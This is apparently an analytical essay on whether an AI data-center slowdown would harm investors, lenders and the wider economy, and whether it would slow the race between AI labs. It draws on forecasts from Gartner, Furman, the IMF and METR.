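A fairer calculation counts only the cost of each year's use. Suppose that the industry spends $1 trillion in 2026 and $1.5 trillion in each of the next four years, and that each year's data centers open the following January. At the costs in the table, their use through the end of 2030 would cost about $2.9 trillion, which is less than Gartner's $3.6 trillion of revenue. Replacing the 7% interest with Gartner's 12% return raises the cost to $3.5 trillion, still excluding electricity and staff. If interest is 7% but equipment lasts only three years, the cost is about $3.8 trillion and the owners lose money.

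Most of the gap therefore comes from counting the costs of long-lived assets early, but the owners are still at risk. In 2031, all $7 trillion of data centers would be in service and would cost about $1.5 trillion a year, while Gartner's revenue forecast averages only about $0.7 trillion a year. Unless annual revenue has reached at least twice that average by then, the owners will still have to take write-downs. Gartner doesn't expect the 12% return before the end of 2032.

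### The case that demand will catch up

People who think the spending is justified can point to Gartner's November forecast that worldwide spending on AI infrastructure would rise 53% in 2027 to $2.4 trillion, partly because customers were expanding their everyday use of models faster than the firm had expected. (This must be a broader measure than October's, since it implies almost $1.6 trillion for 2026.) In September, Gartner described demand for infrastructure as strong despite rising memory prices. According to Software Strategies Blog, every major forecast of AI infrastructure spending went up during 2026, although the figures for 2030 still range from $1.21 trillion to $3.8 trillion.

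Such forecasts are poor evidence on this question because they mostly measure what builders intend to buy, and the builders may be wrong. Sales of the models are better evidence. IANS's *Global AI spending to surge by 49.5 pc this year* (2026) reports that Gartner raised its estimate of 2026 growth in spending on generative AI models from 110% to 117%. That money comes from customers, and together with the labs' own results it shows that demand has not stalled.

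AI revenue also has plenty of room to grow. The median firm on Ramp spends about $16 per employee a month on AI, and few companies have handed whole processes over to it. Anthropic says its agents use more compute than its other products, so a company that moves from chatbots to agents becomes a much larger customer without hiring anybody. Rajan's premise that most firms have barely started using AI is therefore also the best reason to expect revenue to keep growing.

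If companies need five to ten years to reorganize, as the head of India's technology association suggested, many of them will finish after the chips bought in 2026 have worn out. Investors in the railroads and the telecom networks often lost their money, but the tracks and cables were still there when the traffic came. Two-thirds of the money spent on an AI campus buys equipment that won't last that long, though the buildings and grid connections should still be usable in 2035.

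In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) estimate how much growth investors must expect to justify their spending on AI. Their scenarios imply between 5 and 58 percentage points of additional cumulative GDP growth by 2030, with AI making up between 8% and 39% of the economy. The low end would require a good decade of growth, while the high end would be unprecedented in a rich country. Because the calculation assumes that investors are rational, it can't be used to judge whether their expectations are correct.

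Gomes (2026), in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom*, argues against caution. Inflation eventually appears in the statistics, but the productivity a country loses when investments aren't made never does. If the data centers and the businesses around them develop elsewhere, cheaper credit a few years later may not bring them back. This is a fair warning about stopping investment, but it applies less to a slowdown in which the United States still adds compute every year.

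The spending of 2026 will probably pay for itself if the labs keep growing at roughly their present rate for another year. The plans for 2027 through 2030 are harder to defend because they need revenue to keep multiplying while token prices fall and most customers adopt AI slowly. A slowdown that trims those later plans is more likely to prevent losses than to sacrifice profits, but one that leaves campuses now under construction unfinished will mostly create losses.

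### How the risk moves

Rajan warned in May about companies with heavy debts, but much of the borrowing for data centers does not appear among the debts of any well-known company. Meta's Hyperion project, which Van Nieuwerburgh analyzes in detail in his March draft, is an example.

Hyperion is a campus of about two gigawatts that will cost around $30 billion, roughly the price of the buildings and power supply without the chips. Meta was the sole owner at first, then sold 80% to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. Private credit firms lend or invest large investors' money without going through a bank or the public bond market. Their joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion in October 2025, so about 90% of the project is funded by debt. Debt made up only 25% of Meta's own balance sheet at the end of 2025.

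Meta will rent the whole campus under five successive four-year leases, from 2029 to 2049, when Beignet's bonds fall due. Lenders want twenty years of steady rent, but Meta wants to be able to leave if its needs change, so the deal includes a guarantee. If Meta leaves, Beignet offers the campus for sale, and Meta pays the difference if the price is below an agreed minimum. With a minimum of $20 billion and a best offer of $12 billion, for example, Meta would owe $8 billion.

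Meta will have to pay the rent or honor the guarantee, but under American accounting rules neither obligation appears on its balance sheet yet. Beignet pays 6.58% on its bonds, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid to borrow directly, and the difference adds up to more than $5 billion over the life of the debt. In return, Meta keeps the obligations off its balance sheet, and investors can keep valuing it as a software company rather than as an owner of data centers with large electricity bills.

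Other hyperscalers have made similar promises. Van Nieuwerburgh cites an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that they had $970 billion of lease commitments, $660 billion of which was not on their balance sheets. The labs also benefit, because when they rent through Microsoft or Amazon, the lender can rely on the larger company's credit. OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating in March, so a developer would have struggled to borrow against their rent alone.

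A developer sets up a separate company for each project, known as a special-purpose company, which owns only that project. If the company fails, its lenders can take the campus but have no claim on the developer's other property, and the developer's other creditors have no claim on the campus. This limits how far a single failure spreads, but it also makes it much harder for an outsider to add up what everybody owes.

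These arrangements determine who bears the loss if a data center stands empty, but they don't make that less likely. At Hyperion, Meta has kept most of that risk through its guarantee, and the bondholders' main worry is whether Meta will still be able to pay in the 2040s. If a campus has no such guarantor, its owners and lenders bear the loss.

### Who loses first

Owners lose money before lenders do. Suppose a special-purpose company owns $13.7 billion of buildings and power supply and has borrowed 80% of the price, or about $11 billion, which is near the top of Van Nieuwerburgh's usual range for such projects. If the market weakens and the property loses 30% of its value, it will sell for about $9.6 billion. The owners will lose their entire investment, and the lenders will be short by about $1.4 billion.

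Neoclouds are in the weakest position because many of them own the short-lived equipment in the data center, and their customers, like CoreWeave's, can leave before the neoclouds' debts and leases end. A hyperscaler that needs less compute can move its work from rented data centers into its own, so the drop in demand would affect its landlords and the neoclouds that serve it first. Amazon can also support an unprofitable data center with earnings from its other businesses, while CoreWeave has no such businesses to draw on.

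*AI Infrastructure Faces $3.5T Impairment by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports Gartner's prediction that more than 80% of independent neoclouds will cease operations by 2030. In June, Gartner (2026) was more optimistic, predicting that neoclouds would win 20% of a $267 billion AI cloud market by the same year. Both predictions could come true if a few large survivors took most of the business. Twenty percent of that market is about $53 billion a year, which would cover the cost of only six gigawatts at $9 billion each. If Gartner is right about the size of the market, it can't support many survivors.

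Equipment suppliers can lose sales even when nobody defaults, because their sales depend on how much capacity the industry adds each year rather than how much it already has. If developers add seven gigawatts in a year instead of ten, sales of equipment for new campuses fall by 30%, from about $273 billion to $191 billion. Sales of replacements for worn-out chips would offset part of the drop. Even so, a mild slowdown in building can severely reduce sales for Nvidia and the companies that make its chips and memory.

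Owners of finished data centers could still gain if shortages of power or chips caused the slowdown, as Van Nieuwerburgh allows, though developers still waiting for power or chips would suffer.

At the end of 2025, the sums were still manageable for lenders as a group. Aldasoro and colleagues put private credit loans to AI-related firms at $200 billion, 8% of all private credit. A 30% loss on those loans would be $60 billion, about 2.4% of all private credit. Individual funds might fail, but the industry would survive. In *Financing the AI boom*, another BIS bulletin, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) therefore judged in January that the risks to financial stability were moderate, provided that AI companies met investors' high expectations for their earnings.

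AI companies have borrowed far more since then, even with September's lull in new debt. Van Nieuwerburgh cites early evidence that some lenders are making data center mortgages to sell them on. A lender who plans to sell a loan within months has little reason to ask who will rent the building in fifteen years. The buyers may also think the loans are safer than they are. Shares in listed data center landlords used to move about half as much as the stock market, which made them fairly defensive, but they now move about as much as the market. Gomes complains that the Federal Reserve doesn't know who would ultimately bear the losses, and the layers of leases, joint ventures and special-purpose companies make that hard to find out before a large borrower fails.

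## What does a slowdown do to the wider economy?

The most serious objection to Rajan's case is that a slowdown could cost people work even if they never lent money to data centers, such as electricians in Virginia and chip engineers in Korea. If enough people lose work, their losses could easily exceed what a bank gains by spending another year on its chatbot. The objection is serious because the build-out has supported American growth and share prices during a year of very expensive oil. Some economists think it has added a fraction of one percent to GDP, while others think the country would be in recession without it.

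### The recession warnings

Larry Fink, who runs BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, told CNBC on 14 October that if the United States imposed a moratorium on data centers, "we will be in a recession". He said this was because a large part of the American economy now depends on data center spending, according to Compute Forecast's *BlackRock’s Larry Fink Warns AI Data Center Halt Risks Recession* (2026). 赵's *贝莱德CEO Larry Fink警告：AI基建已成美国经济支柱，暂停数据中心建设将触发衰退* reports that he pointed to the demand for construction workers, computing hardware and grid equipment, and attributed most of the public's concerns to misinformation.

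Fink was slightly more cautious after the Democrats won the midterms. *贝莱德CEO芬克：收紧AI监管或拖累美国经济，冻结数据中心建设是错棋* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that he said tighter regulation of AI "could" cause a recession, and that a political freeze on data centers would be a mistake that kept AI expensive to use. He also estimated that AI investment in the United States was $7 trillion to $9 trillion short of funding, and proposed to fill part of the gap by packaging loans on AI chips and selling them to investors, as banks do with car loans and mortgages. Asset managers would earn fees on that business, so Fink has a financial interest in the answer.

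Van Nieuwerburgh is much more worried than Fink about the industry's debts, but he says much the same in Columbia Business School's *The data center dilemma*: "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers."

Claims like these usually come from subtracting technology investment from GDP growth. Fortune (2025) reported a calculation by Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up only 4% of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but 92% of its growth. Furman warned against concluding that the economy would hardly have grown without that investment. Without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown faster, which he guessed might have made up for about half of the lost growth.

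Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, calls the subtraction partial equilibrium thinking, which means changing one thing while holding the rest of the economy fixed. But an electrician who isn't wiring a data center may wire a hospital instead.

### Furman's simulation

In November 2026 Furman replaced his guess with a simulation in FRB/US, a model of the American economy that Federal Reserve staff have used for forecasts since 1996. Its 284 equations describe how households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets affect one another, and economists estimated about 60 of them from decades of data. Chinn (2026), in *Furman and FRB/US on the AI Boom’s Impact*, recommends the simulation to anyone who wants a general equilibrium view, in which the rest of the economy adjusts too.

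Furman puts current spending on data centers, computers and communications equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. This is three times the share in the BIS bulletin, probably because it includes a lot of equipment unrelated to AI. Companies would have bought some of it anyway, so Furman isolated the spending above its 2015–2022 trend. This excess began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. In the model, it raised GDP by only about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage point.

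The effect is small because Americans import most of the equipment. GDP measures what a country produces. When an American company buys $100 million of servers from Taiwan, investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the same amount for imports, so GDP doesn't change. Furman assumes that American buyers import close to 90% of their computers and 80% of their communications equipment, but only about 10% of what goes into construction. On average, 75% of the money goes abroad, which is about one percentage point of the 1.3% of GDP. The remaining 0.3 points are spent on American output.

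The result is fairly sensitive to this assumption. Applying Furman's percentages to Van Nieuwerburgh's one-gigawatt campus, where buildings and power supply make up a third of the cost, gives an import share of only about 63%. At that share, spending on American output would be nearly 0.5% of GDP. But Furman thinks the trade data point to a share above 75%, which would make the effect smaller than 0.3%.

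Furman also projected two paths to the end of 2028. If the extra spending stays at 1.6% of GDP, the level it should reach by the end of 2026, GDP will be about 0.45% higher than without the boom. If the spending keeps growing by another half a percent of GDP each year, GDP will be about 0.7% higher. The difference between the two paths is a fair estimate of a true slowdown's effect, because on the lower path companies keep building at a record rate but stop increasing it. By this estimate, a slowdown would lower GDP by a quarter of one percent and raise unemployment by 0.1 percentage point.

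Those figures leave out share prices, which Furman finds matter more than the building of data centers. Shareholders spend somewhat more when share prices rise, and seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American listed companies since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. When Furman adds the AI part of the stock market boom to the simulation, the total effect rises to about 0.6% of GDP and 0.3 percentage points of unemployment. In a labor force of about 170 million, that is about half a million jobs, and building data centers accounts for only about a third of them.

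In *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, Josh Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, calculates by hand how much a fall in share prices would reduce household spending. He supposes that prices fall from 40 times companies' profits to 30. Households would lose $10 trillion and cut their spending by about two cents for each dollar lost, or $200 billion. That is roughly 0.65% of GDP, although he thinks the effect may be smaller because prices could take more than a year to fall that far. By the same rule, November's loss of about $3 trillion would reduce spending by $60 billion, a little under 0.2% of GDP, if prices stayed down and Americans owned all the shares.

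If data center spending returned to its trend and the AI gains in share prices disappeared, growth in Furman's model would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. He says this would be nothing like a recession, but adds that the estimate comes from one model and he isn't sure it is correct.

A real slump could be worse than the FRB/US simulation suggests, for three reasons. First, the model treats a bust as a boom in reverse. A lender who has lost money on a neocloud may refuse a loan to a restaurant chain, but few lenders gave restaurant chains extra loans because neoclouds were doing well. Second, people in the simulation base their expectations on past patterns in the data, so they don't react to fears about what Congress might do in January. Third, the simulation assumes that the Federal Reserve follows its usual rule and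 cuts interest rates as the economy weakens.

Furman also leaves out any effect of AI on productivity, and that effect could make a slowdown more harmful in the long run. Carollo and colleagues found only small effects so far, but small gains add up over time. If AI raises annual productivity growth by 0.2 percentage points, the top of the Bank of England's estimated range, its contribution after three years will equal the 0.6% in Furman's simulation. A slowdown would delay part of that gain, but probably only a small part at first, because existing data centers would keep running and most companies make little use of the AI they can already buy.

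### How large a loss would it take?

The research firm Capital Economics expects an AI pullback to slow American growth without causing a recession, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Stephen Brown, the firm's chief North America economist, says data centers take a long time to build, so developers will probably finish their current projects even if they plan fewer new ones. He adds that foreign factories make much of the hardware, and that technology companies have hired few people during the boom, so they have few to lay off. His colleague Neil Shearing estimates that a pullback would reduce growth by about 0.3 percentage points. Shearing also points out that American factories made more of the equipment in the dot-com boom, and that heavily indebted banks played a larger part in the housing crisis of the 2000s.

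Brown's forecast assumes that demand for AI services stays firm, which investors doubted all autumn. If customers stopped buying, developers would have less reason to finish the data centers they had started. Capital Economics also expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and then shrink in 2028, which would be worse than a slowdown.

The IMF's October estimate of the damage is larger. If companies cut their AI spending steeply and asset prices fell as a result, American GDP could be 1.8% lower by 2028 and world GDP 1.1% lower, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Says Central Banks Must Weigh an AI Growth Slowdown* (2026). This is more than twice the loss in Furman's simulation.

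The last column of the table subtracts each loss from the growth the economy would otherwise have had, assuming the loss begins in 2027. The baseline is the IMF's main forecast of 2.3% American growth in both 2026 and 2027, as reported in Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026).

| Forecaster | What happens | Loss of American output | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
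| Shearing | AI investment pulls back | 0.3 points of growth | 2.0% |
| Furman | Building returns to trend, AI share gains vanish | 0.5 points of growth, then 0.25 | 1.8% |
| IMF | AI investment falls sharply, asset prices fall | 1.8% of GDP by 2028 | 1.4%, if spread over two years |
| Fink | Moratorium on data centers | Recession, no figure | Below zero |

A year of 1.4% growth can include some bad quarters, so the IMF's case is compatible with a short recession. Fink's prediction requires a much larger loss, because a moratorium would have to remove about $770 billion of output to wipe out 2.3% growth. If it ended all $840 billion of annual spending at once, including the computers that companies buy every year, American output would fall directly by about $210 billion, since three-quarters of that spending is on imports. By Bivens's rule, shares would have to lose $28 trillion in value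 to account for the remaining $560 billion, more than nine times the November loss.

Laid-off workers would spend less, and frightened lenders might stop lending to healthy companies, so a smaller fall in share prices could be enough to cause a recession. But a moratorium like New York's covers only new data centers, and existing ones would keep buying chips. A recession on Fink's terms is possible, but it would require both a financial crisis and a halt in construction.

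A milder slowdown may not push growth below the IMF's forecast of a steady 2.3%, which already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*).

IMF head Kristalina Georgieva advised central banks on 6 November to consider any AI slowdown when deciding how to fight stubborn inflation. Higher interest rates reduce inflation by making households and companies spend less. An AI slowdown also reduces spending, so a central bank that ignored it might raise rates too far. The American economy was already at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment, with inflation above its target. The Fed would therefore have had to suppress some of the boom's extra demand anyway, and losing that part does little harm.

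High oil prices make the advice harder to follow. The IMF's forecast assumes that oil will average about $96 a barrel in 2026, 41% more than in 2025, and that shipments through the Strait of Hormuz will not resume until March 2027. Georgieva said that AI investment was cushioning this shock in some countries. If that investment falls while oil is still expensive, a central bank may face both weak growth and high inflation, and cutting interest rates to support growth would make inflation worse.

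### Crowding out

Krugman is more concerned about what the country gives up to build the data centers than about losing them. Economists usually use the term "crowding out" for an effect of government borrowing. At full employment, companies and households already use all the credit that savers will provide at the going interest rate. A government that wants to borrow more has to offer a higher rate, and some companies then cancel projects. Borrowing by technology companies has the same effect, and Krugman considers the AI boom the main cause of the rise in long-term interest rates.

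AI companies are not very sensitive to interest rates because their chips lose value quickly. Suppose $100 of chips lasts five years. The owner loses $20 a year in value and pays $5 in interest at 5%, for a total of $25. If the rate rises to 7%, the total rises by 8%, to $27. A $100 warehouse that lasts forty years loses only $2.50 a year in value, so the same rate increase raises its yearly cost by 27%, from $7.50 to $9.50. The warehouse's developer is therefore much more likely to cancel than the chip buyer, even though spending on chips caused the rate increase.

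Besides money, data centers compete for scarce electricity, memory chips and builders. Their demand for memory chips has raised costs for makers of cars and personal computers. Ma (2025) reports in *Massive AI spending has a ‘crowding out’ effect* that the economist Neil Dutta was already worried in August 2025 that the rush to build data centers could make it harder to build houses.

The investment figures fit Krugman's account. Furman finds that private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, or by about $235 billion a year. Over the past year, construction of factories fell by 22%, and construction of offices and warehouses by 13% each. AI can't have caused all of these declines. Companies need fewer offices now that many people work from home, and federal subsidies had made factory construction unusually high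 in 2023 and 2024. Inflation from expensive oil would also have pushed up interest rates even without any data centers.

Technology booms don't always crowd out other investment. In the 1990s, technology investment soared and other investment rose too. Krugman attributes this mainly to large inflows of foreign money, which financed the boom without reducing the credit available to others. He sees no sign of such inflows this time. If they began, a data center slowdown would free less credit for other borrowers.

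Imports limit both the damage a slowdown does and the resources it frees. Canceling an American company's order for Taiwanese servers frees no American workers to build houses, though it does free credit and may free memory chips and electricity. Canceling the building frees electricians and concrete, but construction is the smaller part of the spending. Furman's 0.3% figure already accounts for the harm that higher interest rates do to housing and similar investment, so subtracting Krugman's gains from Furman's modest losses would count those gains twice.

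Krugman's argument holds only near full employment. In a slump, workers and savings lie idle, and one borrower's spending can encourage others to invest by giving their customers more money. He points to the years after 2008, when conservatives used the fear of crowding out to justify cuts in public spending, and the cuts deepened the slumps in Europe. If a crash in AI shares caused a recession, abandoning a data center would leave its electricians unemployed, and a manufacturer with falling sales wouldn't build a new production line however low interest rates were.

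The cause of the slowdown matters as much for the wider economy as it does for lenders. If permits and power shortages hold back data centers while the rest of the economy is busy, interest rates should fall and other investment should recover. But if lenders panic, they may charge every risky company more to borrow, including the companies that data centers were crowding out.

Krugman also rejects the idea that companies must know best where to invest. Taxpayers effectively subsidize data centers through the tax code, and Meta spent $80 billion on its "metaverse" before largely giving it up. These are good reasons to doubt that every data center is worth more than the houses and factories it displaces, but whether the houses and factories would have been better investments depends on whether the AI spending pays off.

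### Taiwan and Korea

A slowdown would cut American imports of data center equipment, which would limit the damage to American GDP but reduce the exports of the countries that make the equipment. Shearing expects a pullback to hurt Taiwan and Korea more than the United States. TSMC makes AI chips in Taiwan, and Korean companies such as Samsung supply memory.

Suppose a country earns 10% of its GDP by making AI equipment. If new data centers added seven gigawatts a year instead of ten, orders would fall by 30%, and the country could lose up to 3% of its GDP. That is ten times Shearing's estimate for the United States, even though the number of data centers would still be growing. Memory makers could recover some of the loss by selling more to phone and computer companies, which have been short of supplies, but probably at lower prices.

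The IMF's October outlook shows how much these countries have gained. The strongest economies in it have close ties to the AI hardware supply chain and little exposure to the energy shock. It also finds that the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imports of AI equipment, so a supplier that loses American orders has few alternative markets of similar size. Poor countries that import their energy and sell nothing to the AI industry have far less to lose directly, and cheaper credit would help them.

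### India

India could gain from a slowdown, according to Sanjay Malhotra, who now holds Rajan's old job as governor of the Reserve Bank of India. He said in early October that a fall in AI investment or earnings could cause a sharp drop in the price of financial assets, but that India might attract more foreign capital if the drop happened in advanced countries (Dey, 2026, *AI investment boom supports markets, but slowdown could trigger sharp repricing*). An investor who sells American technology shares has to put the money somewhere, and India's stock market depends much less on AI.

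A gentle decline might have that effect, but a panic probably would not. In 2008 foreign investors sold Indian shares heavily because they wanted cash and safe bonds, even though the crisis had started in the United States. On 5 November 2026 investors again moved toward bonds. Malhotra also warned that bond yields were rising around the world, which gives investors another reason to keep their money in richer countries.

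Sunil Bharti Mittal, the chairman of Bharti Enterprises, hopes India will attract computing and data center projects as well as capital. In EconoTimes' *India Could Gain From U.S. AI Spending Cooldown, Mittal Says* (2026), he compares the AI boom with the dot-com cycle and expects the technology to outlast any shakeout. His group has a data center business, so he would benefit if projects moved to India.

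India is starting from a low base, with about 1.6 gigawatts of data centers, up from 0.4 in 2020. Its government's shared computing program has just over 45,000 chips, about a tenth of what Van Nieuwerburgh's one-gigawatt campus would hold. The rating agency Crisil projects that India's rentable data center capacity will grow fivefold, to 7.5 gigawatts, by March 2030. If 5% of the 183 gigawatts in Van Nieuwerburgh's American scenario moved to India, that would add about nine gigawatts, more than Crisil's projected total.

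Whether any projects move to India depends on why American building slows. A developer has good reason to try Mumbai if American voters refuse data centers that customers still want, but a data center there will lose money too if customers don't want to pay for the compute. Developers in India also face familiar constraints, which Crisil says include power supply, grid connections, approvals and heavy debts. More than 95% of the capacity under construction there already has a customer, which suggests real demand, but EconoTimes notes that the figures show India's own growth rather than a shift of investment from the United States. Other countries also want the projects, and SoftBank has already committed to build five gigawatts of capacity in France.

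## Would slower building also slow the race between AI labs?

Workers and governments need time to adapt mainly because AI models keep improving. The breathing space Rajan welcomes therefore helps them less if the labs can do research just as fast with fewer new data centers. Rajan attributes the labs' spending to each one's hope of being first with a self-improving model. If he is right, research may be the last thing they cut, so slower building might not slow the race much.

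### Why a small lead might grow

Suppose a lab needs 12 months to build its next model, and each new model halves the time it takes to build the one after. The lab finishes models after 12, 18, 21, 22.5 and 23.25 months. A rival on the same path, three months behind, finishes its models after 15, 21 and 24 months. At month 15 each lab has one new model, but by month 23.25 the leader has five and the rival has two. The rival is still three months behind, but the leader now needs less than a month to build a model.

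If every model takes 12 months instead, the rival is never more than one model behind and catches up three months after each release. So the belief in a decisive lead depends on AI speeding up research faster than the remaining problems get harder.

At least one lab has put a version of this belief in a legal document. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the core of the company's business plan, as set out in its prospectus, as "closing the loop", or having models build their successors. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

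### Is a single winner implausible?

In May, Rajan said it was implausible that one lab would rule the AI world, because he expected rivals to catch up. The evidence so far supports him. Anthropic took in far more revenue than OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, but Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's during those months.

Followers also have a cost advantage because they can learn from frontier labs which ideas work at scale and skip much of the expense of testing many ideas themselves, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing and AI. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from the same group, reported in June that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January. MacCarthy and Klaus note that companies are already moving from expensive frontier models to open-weight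 ones to control their costs. If a bank takes two years to reorganize a department, a lab can't charge it much for a four-month lead.

But the lag in months could increase if only the leader speeds up. Suppose the leader doubles its pace while the open-weight developers keep their current one. After a year, the leader has made two years' worth of progress and the others one, and the lag has grown from four months to eight. An eight-month lead would still be a long way from ruling the AI world, but it would be more valuable than any lab's current lead.

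Rajan's argument about customers also has a gap. A lab with a much better model doesn't have to wait for banks to adopt it, because the lab can use the model to design drugs or write software and sell them. Labs may also race even if none of them can win enormous profits. A lab that expects to lose its customers if it falls a year behind has enough reason to keep training, and Anthropic expresses that fear in its prospectus. Rajan's argument that no single lab will win is a good reason for investors to expect lower profits, but it doesn't give any one lab a reason to stop.

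### AI that does AI research

The evidence that AI can speed up its own development has become much stronger since May. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated in September that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

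The best outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a measured speedup of 1.9 times, with 95% confidence that the true figure lies between 1.5 and 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup.

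Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That explanation fits Rajan's argument, since it implies that rivals could catch up faster if they knew what Anthropic knows. METR's estimate drops to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers, although the difference may come from how Anthropic's models perform on the benchmarks.

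Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's tests of publicly available models. The tests measured how long a task, in hours of skilled human work, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. That length has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, and is now up to 27 hours for the best models.

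These tests mostly use tasks with checkable answers. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its employees found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If models can't judge which research is worth doing, people still have to choose the direction, which will limit how much each generation of models can shorten the development of the next. The evidence therefore supports the first part of the race theory, that AI now speeds up AI research. It doesn't yet show that the speedup will keep growing, or that one lab will keep it for itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that recursive self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry. He knows his own company best, but if he is right about the others, the leader may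 not pull away.

### Who goes short when compute is scarce

AI labs use compute to run experiments, train the models they will release, and serve customers. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers. At the three companies Epoch has studied (OpenAI and the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai), final training runs account for only a small share of spending on research and training compute. Most of the rest goes to experiments.

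The table starts with a lab that has 100 units of compute, divided in the same proportions as Anthropic's was. The lab plans to double its total next year, but a shortage of new data centers leaves it with 150 units.

| | Research and training | Customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Next year, as planned | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Shortage, both cut equally | 90 | 60 | 150 |
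| Shortage, customers protected | 70 | 80 | 150 |
| Shortage, research protected | 120 | 30 | 150 |

Even if the lab gives its customers all the compute it had planned to, it still has more for research than it had this year. Research compute would shrink only if the shortage were worse or customers needed more.

A lab that relies on revenue has good reason to keep serving its customers. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). If it turned customers away, it would lose the money that pays for research, and those customers might not come back. A lab with plenty of investors' money, or one that expects to win the race within two years, would be more willing to make customers wait.

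It is unclear how quickly labs can move compute between research and serving customers. An analyst quoted by ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, said that research and customers compete for compute inside the leading companies. A reader replied that research teams get fixed budgets in advance and always queue enough experiments to use them up. If the reader is right, a sudden shortage would first mean slower replies or tighter usage limits for customers, and would affect research only when the lab sets its next budget.

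Efficiency gains make it easier to protect research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year while compute had grown 2.6 times, so each unit of compute did about 1.8 times as much work. With another gain like that, the 30 units left for customers in the last row could do as much as 53 units do today. The lab could put its research first and still do a third more work for customers than this year. But customers would probably want far more than that, since Epoch found in June that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply.

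The labs can also outbid other users for compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped labs together probably used less than half. If those five had 45 units out of 100 and the total grew to only 130, they could still increase their compute by two-thirds by buying all the new capacity. The shortage would then fall on universities, smaller AI companies and firms that run their own models, which are not in the race.

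Labs are already renting computing capacity from one another. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which owns the lab that makes the Grok models, now rents part of its data centers to Anthropic and Google. Forlini puts Anthropic's deals with SpaceX at up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Rajan predicted in May that labs might use less compute for training and sell the rest to ordinary companies. SpaceX has begun to do something similar, but its biggest known customer is another lab in the race.

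A shortage could also change which lab leads. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply much of Anthropic's compute and also sell their own AI. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". Google can give its own researchers first claim on its data centers, and Anthropic can only hold Google to the contract between them. Anthropic has begun to lease data centers more directly, with $125.2 billion of rent due over five years. But a lab that starts building during a shortage will pay more and wait longer.

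### How much would research slow?

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out a simple model that can be used to estimate the effect. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic study. In the model, a lab improves by training with more compute and by finding better methods, which let it get the same result from less compute. Finding better methods takes researchers' labor and compute for experiments, and Cotra gives the two equal weight.

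Suppose better methods used to provide 60% of a lab's progress and bigger training runs 40%. If training compute grows no faster than before, doubling the total requires the contribution from methods to rise from 0.6 to 1.6, or about 2.7 times. If experiment compute also grows no faster, labor has to speed up by the square of that, or about seven times. Cotra's estimate is closer to ten times, because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

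In the same model, if a shortage leads the lab in the table to cut compute for research and customers equally, it has a quarter less experiment compute than it planned. The contribution from methods falls from 1.6 to about 1.4 (1.6 times the square root of 0.75). Training compute grows by half instead of doubling, so its contribution falls from 0.4 to about 0.2. Progress slows from 2.0 times the old pace to 1.6 times. If the lab cuts only research compute, progress slows to 1.3 times the old pace.

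On these assumptions, halving the growth in a lab's compute would slow its research noticeably but leave it faster than it was in 2025. The result depends heavily on whether labor can replace experiments. AI agents can choose better experiments and catch mistakes before an expensive run. But if every idea needs a test of a certain size, faster researchers will only lengthen the queue for compute. In that case, the shortage would cancel the whole speedup, and a lab that protected its customers' access to compute would progress at roughly the old pace.

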